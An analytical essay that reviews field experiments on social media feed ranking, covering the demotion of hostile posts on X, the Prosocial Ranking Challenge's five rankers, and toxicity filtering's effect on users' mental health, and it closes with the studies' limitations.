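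Even a clear result from these experiments wouldn't measure the welfare gap, because a chronological feed is only a baseline, not a feed aligned to users' welfare. It puts a dull post from a minute ago above an excellent one from an hour ago, and it gives the most space to whoever posts most often. On X it also leaves out accounts the user doesn't follow, so switching changes which posts are available as well as their order. Suppose the engagement feed and the chronological feed both score 50 on some measure of welfare. The best possible feed might score 51 or 80, but an experiment comparing only the first two would show no effect in either case.

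### Moving hostile posts up or down

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) kept X's algorithmic feed but changed the position of hostile political posts. A language model scored political posts for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. Posts that expressed at least four counted as hostile, and these made up about 11% of what participants normally saw.

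The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, with the first three as a baseline. It pushed hostile posts far down the feed for one group and inserted extra ones for another, and each group had its own control group. All 1,256 participants had agreed to use X only through a web browser.

| | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts added |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
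| Change in exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party after the experiment (0 to 100) | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Anger while using the feed (0 to 100) | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness while using the feed (0 to 100) | −3.7 | +4.4 |
| Share of posts reposted, controls → treated | 0.74% → 0.46% | 0.52% → 1.07% |
| Share of posts liked, controls → treated | 4.96% → 4.15% | 4.48% → 5.46% |

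A two-degree change in warmth is about as large as the cooling between American partisans over three years. Most participants noticed no change to their feeds, so they probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. But both estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for moving posts down runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. Adding 23% more hostile posts also had as large an effect as removing 91% of them, which is a little odd.

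The effects on anger and sadness appeared only in short surveys inside the feed. When participants looked back over the week, the treated groups reported the same emotions as the controls.

No effect on engagement was statistically significant, and Piccardi and colleagues infer that any real effect would be small. That inference seems too confident for reposts, whose rate was 38% lower in one treated group and twice as high in the other. Both differences are in the direction you would expect if hostile posts attract reposts, but the samples were too small to distinguish a large relative change from chance. However, hostile posts got no more engagement than other political posts, which suggests that X might lose little engagement by demoting them.

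### Five rankers over six months

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five alternative rankers on Facebook, Reddit and X at once, from September 2024 to February 2025. Three of the five came from a competition among researchers. The sample was 9,386 Americans who used at least one of the platforms on a desktop computer, including a control group of 2,729 whose feeds were unaltered.

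The rankers work in quite different ways:

- *Uprank Bridging* moves up posts and comments that classifiers rate highly for qualities such as compassion, curiosity, reasoning and respect.
- *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* does the same, and also moves down insults, threats, fearmongering and moral outrage.
- *Challenging Stereotypes* replaces the most political fifth of the feed with posts that don't fit party stereotypes, such as a prominent conservative supporting a Democratic politician.
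- *Diverse Approval* replaces posts about politics and social issues with ones that a language model expects both average Republicans and average Democrats to find valuable, interesting and engaging.
- *Add News* inserts posts from 95 reliable outlets across the political spectrum, matched to the user's interests, until they make up as much as 15% of the feed.

Across all five combined, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other party shrank by about 1.5 degrees, from an average of around 40. Participants became slightly warmer towards their opponents and slightly cooler towards their own side, though neither change is statistically significant alone. Roughly half of the reduction may therefore come from people liking their own party less, which not everyone would count as an improvement.

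Stray and colleagues measured experience by asking whether people had recently made a meaningful connection on each platform, learned something useful, been affected negatively by something or seen something bad for the world. An index of the answers worsened by 0.038 standard deviations. General well-being, measured with questions about mood, energy and sleep, changed by −0.003, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.04 to +0.03.

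The next table gives each ranker's results. The first two columns are in standard deviations, the others are in minutes of desktop use per day, and † marks results significant at the 5% level.

| Ranker | Polarisation | Experience | Facebook | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042† | −0.016 | −0.37† | +0.48† | −0.22† |
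| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064† | −0.46† | +0.36† | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51† | +0.01 |
| Add News | −0.044† | −0.068† | −0.38† | +0.19 | −0.04 |

Only two rankers reduced polarisation significantly, but the experiment was too small to show that they work better than the other three. Add News was the only one of the five designed to increase people's knowledge of current events rather than to reduce polarisation, and it had no significant effect on that knowledge.

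According to the abstract, the rankers cut use by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit and raised it by 0.32 on X. These figures almost certainly describe only the two bridging rankers, because they match the separate estimates for that pair almost exactly, while a simple average across all five rankers gives −0.29, −0.12 and +0.13. The claim that prosocial ranking increases use of X is therefore weaker than it looks, and Diverse Approval clearly reduced time on X, by about 17%.

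The 16% increase in desktop time under Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic still suggests that X's ordinary feed does not maximise desktop time, because that ranker only reorders posts. X's score also rewards replies, shares and other actions, so the feed does not maximise every measure of engagement. A platform may therefore be able to improve a social outcome without reducing use.

Changes in use also didn't match changes in reported experience. Challenging Stereotypes increased time on X and raised likes, shares and similar actions by nearly 40%, yet people reported worse experiences. A company that measured only engagement on X would have considered it a success. Diverse Approval reduced use of X considerably but left reported experience almost unchanged.

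Stray and colleagues suggest three reasons why some rankers made the experience worse: news can be depressing, posts that contradict people's preconceptions can be unpleasant, and the rankers may have displaced posts that users valued. The last explanation fits Challenging Stereotypes better than Add News, which removed nothing. According to the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's blog post on the results, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the team also had no real chance to test the rankers on users and refine them beforehand, as a company normally would.

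Among participants who hadn't used X on their computers before the rankers started, polarisation fell by only 0.015 standard deviations, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. X may account for much of the overall fall, although the smaller fall in this group could also be due to chance.

### When a cleaner feed made people feel worse

Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, found that users felt worse when toxic posts were removed from their feeds. They used an extension that hid posts and comments on Facebook, X and Reddit if a classifier predicted that at least a third of human readers would call them toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or likely to drive someone out of a conversation. This reduced toxic content from about 7.8% of what users saw to almost nothing.

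The main analysis covers 664 desktop users, some studied during the 2024 election campaign and the rest in mid-2025. After six weeks, an index of anxiety and depression symptoms was 0.15 standard deviations higher with the filter than without it. The share of people with at least moderate symptoms of either condition rose by 12 percentage points. The effect was similar in both periods and still visible after twelve weeks, though less precisely measured.

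Part of the control group lost a similar amount of content at random. Their symptoms did not get worse, so the harm seems to come from losing toxic posts in particular rather than from seeing less content.

Loneliness rose by 0.34 standard deviations, which is the best clue to the reason. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues think that people learn even from an ugly argument that others are present and care about the same things. In line with this, the effect on symptoms was larger for people whose feeds contained more posts by friends and acquaintances. It was also larger for those who saw the other party as evil or less than human, and close to zero for people who mainly used Reddit, where personal ties matter less. But the loneliness estimate is based on 342 survey responses, all from the second period. It falls to 0.21 when less direct evidence from the first period is added.

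The size of the main effect is surprising. For comparison, the researchers cite experiments in which people gave up Facebook for several weeks before an election, and their well-being or emotional state improved by 0.06 to 0.09 standard deviations. Hiding less than a tenth of the feed apparently did more harm than quitting Facebook did good. That is possible if quitting removes both harms and benefits, which partly cancel out, but I would want the result replicated before a platform relied on it.

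Another reason for caution comes from the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, in which "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" moved toxic posts lower in 1,400 people's feeds and had almost no effect on their well-being (+0.003 standard deviations). That experiment used a different questionnaire, though, and people who kept scrolling could still find the posts.

Earlier work with a similar extension found that hiding toxic content also reduces engagement. If both results hold, hiding toxic posts lowers both engagement and readers' mental health, so an engagement maximiser that leaves those posts in place would serve its readers better than this filter does. It might still be worse for people in general. The experiment measured effects on people who read toxic posts, not on the people those posts attack, and Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues cite strong evidence that reducing hateful content online can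 reduce hate crimes. They suggest that platforms keep moderating, but put warnings on toxic posts instead of hiding them and treat posts by friends more leniently than posts by public figures.

### What the experiments leave out

Creators have no reason to adapt to experiments this small. If a whole platform stopped rewarding hostility, politicians and news outlets would probably produce less of it, and the benefits would be larger than those measured in the experiments. Comparisons with a chronological feed have a similar bias, since that feed still contains posts written to rank well in the algorithmic feed.

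But creators could also learn to game the new ranker, and then its benefits would be smaller than the experiments suggest. Stray and colleagues saw a minor version of this problem before they started, when they dropped a classifier for nuance because it mostly rewarded long comments, which anyone can write.

The extensions also work only on desktop computers. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, participants averaged about 8.5 minutes a day on the three platforms in the browser, but half said they spent more than 90 minutes a day on social media. Most of what they saw was therefore unaltered, which should shrink every effect, good or bad. Participants in Piccardi and colleagues' study had agreed to use X only in the browser, and had it open for an average of 44 minutes a day.

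Nobody knows whether the effects grow in proportion to exposure, so multiplying the results by ten would not correct for this. People who browse on a computer and keep a researcher's extension installed may also differ from everyone else, which could bias the results in either direction. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension for the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, only 9,386 kept it for a week and took part in the analysis, and 3,739 answered the final survey. Dropout rates were similar in the treatment and control groups, so the comparison is fair for the people who stayed.

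The experiments changed participants' feeds but not their friends' feeds. People who become less polarised tend to share less polarising material, so changing everyone's feed could reduce polarisation further, and the experiments would again understate the benefit. The experiment with the toxicity filter could also have overstated the filter's harm. Someone whose feed leaves out an argument their friends are having may feel excluded, and this would stop if the platform hid the argument from everyone. However, the filter didn't measurably increase participants' fear of missing out. If they felt lonely because the feed seemed emptier, filtering everyone's feed would not help.

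Short experiments can also miss effects that build up slowly, such as a change in party loyalty, and exaggerate effects that fade once the novelty wears off. Six months is a clear improvement, because users generally take about three months to adjust to a new ranking, but it is still short for people who have used a platform for ten years. Gauthier and colleagues' result also shows that years of algorithmic recommendations may have shaped the control group and the accounts it follows.

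Finally, an extension has few posts to choose from. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the extension typically reordered the first 50 posts the platform supplied, and left videos and photos without captions in place. A platform could choose among thousands of posts, so the experiments probably understate how much a well-designed aligned recommender could achieve.

### How to read a small effect

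A null result for well-being is weak evidence that ranking doesn't matter. Giving up Facebook improves well-being by less than a tenth of a standard deviation, so rearranging part of the feed is unlikely to have a large effect. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge was precise enough to rule out a benefit as large as 0.09 standard deviations, but not one of 0.03. Its rankers also weren't designed to improve well-being, and a recommender designed to do so might do better.

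The significant results also don't show that engagement ranking does serious harm. The fall in polarisation has a p-value of about 0.02, which is not overwhelming evidence for one of ten preregistered outcomes. A change of 0.027 standard deviations could matter across a whole country, but no individual would notice it, and the same rankers worsened reported experience by slightly more. Whether users were better off overall depends on how you weigh the measures.

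Some members of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team are now building GreenEarth, an open-source recommender for Bluesky and related apps that will let people use and create prosocial feeds. These feeds could reach people on their phones and run for years, and creators might begin to respond to them. But users will choose the feeds themselves, so unless the team assigns some at random, it will be hard to separate the effects of the ranking from existing differences between people who choose it and people who don't.
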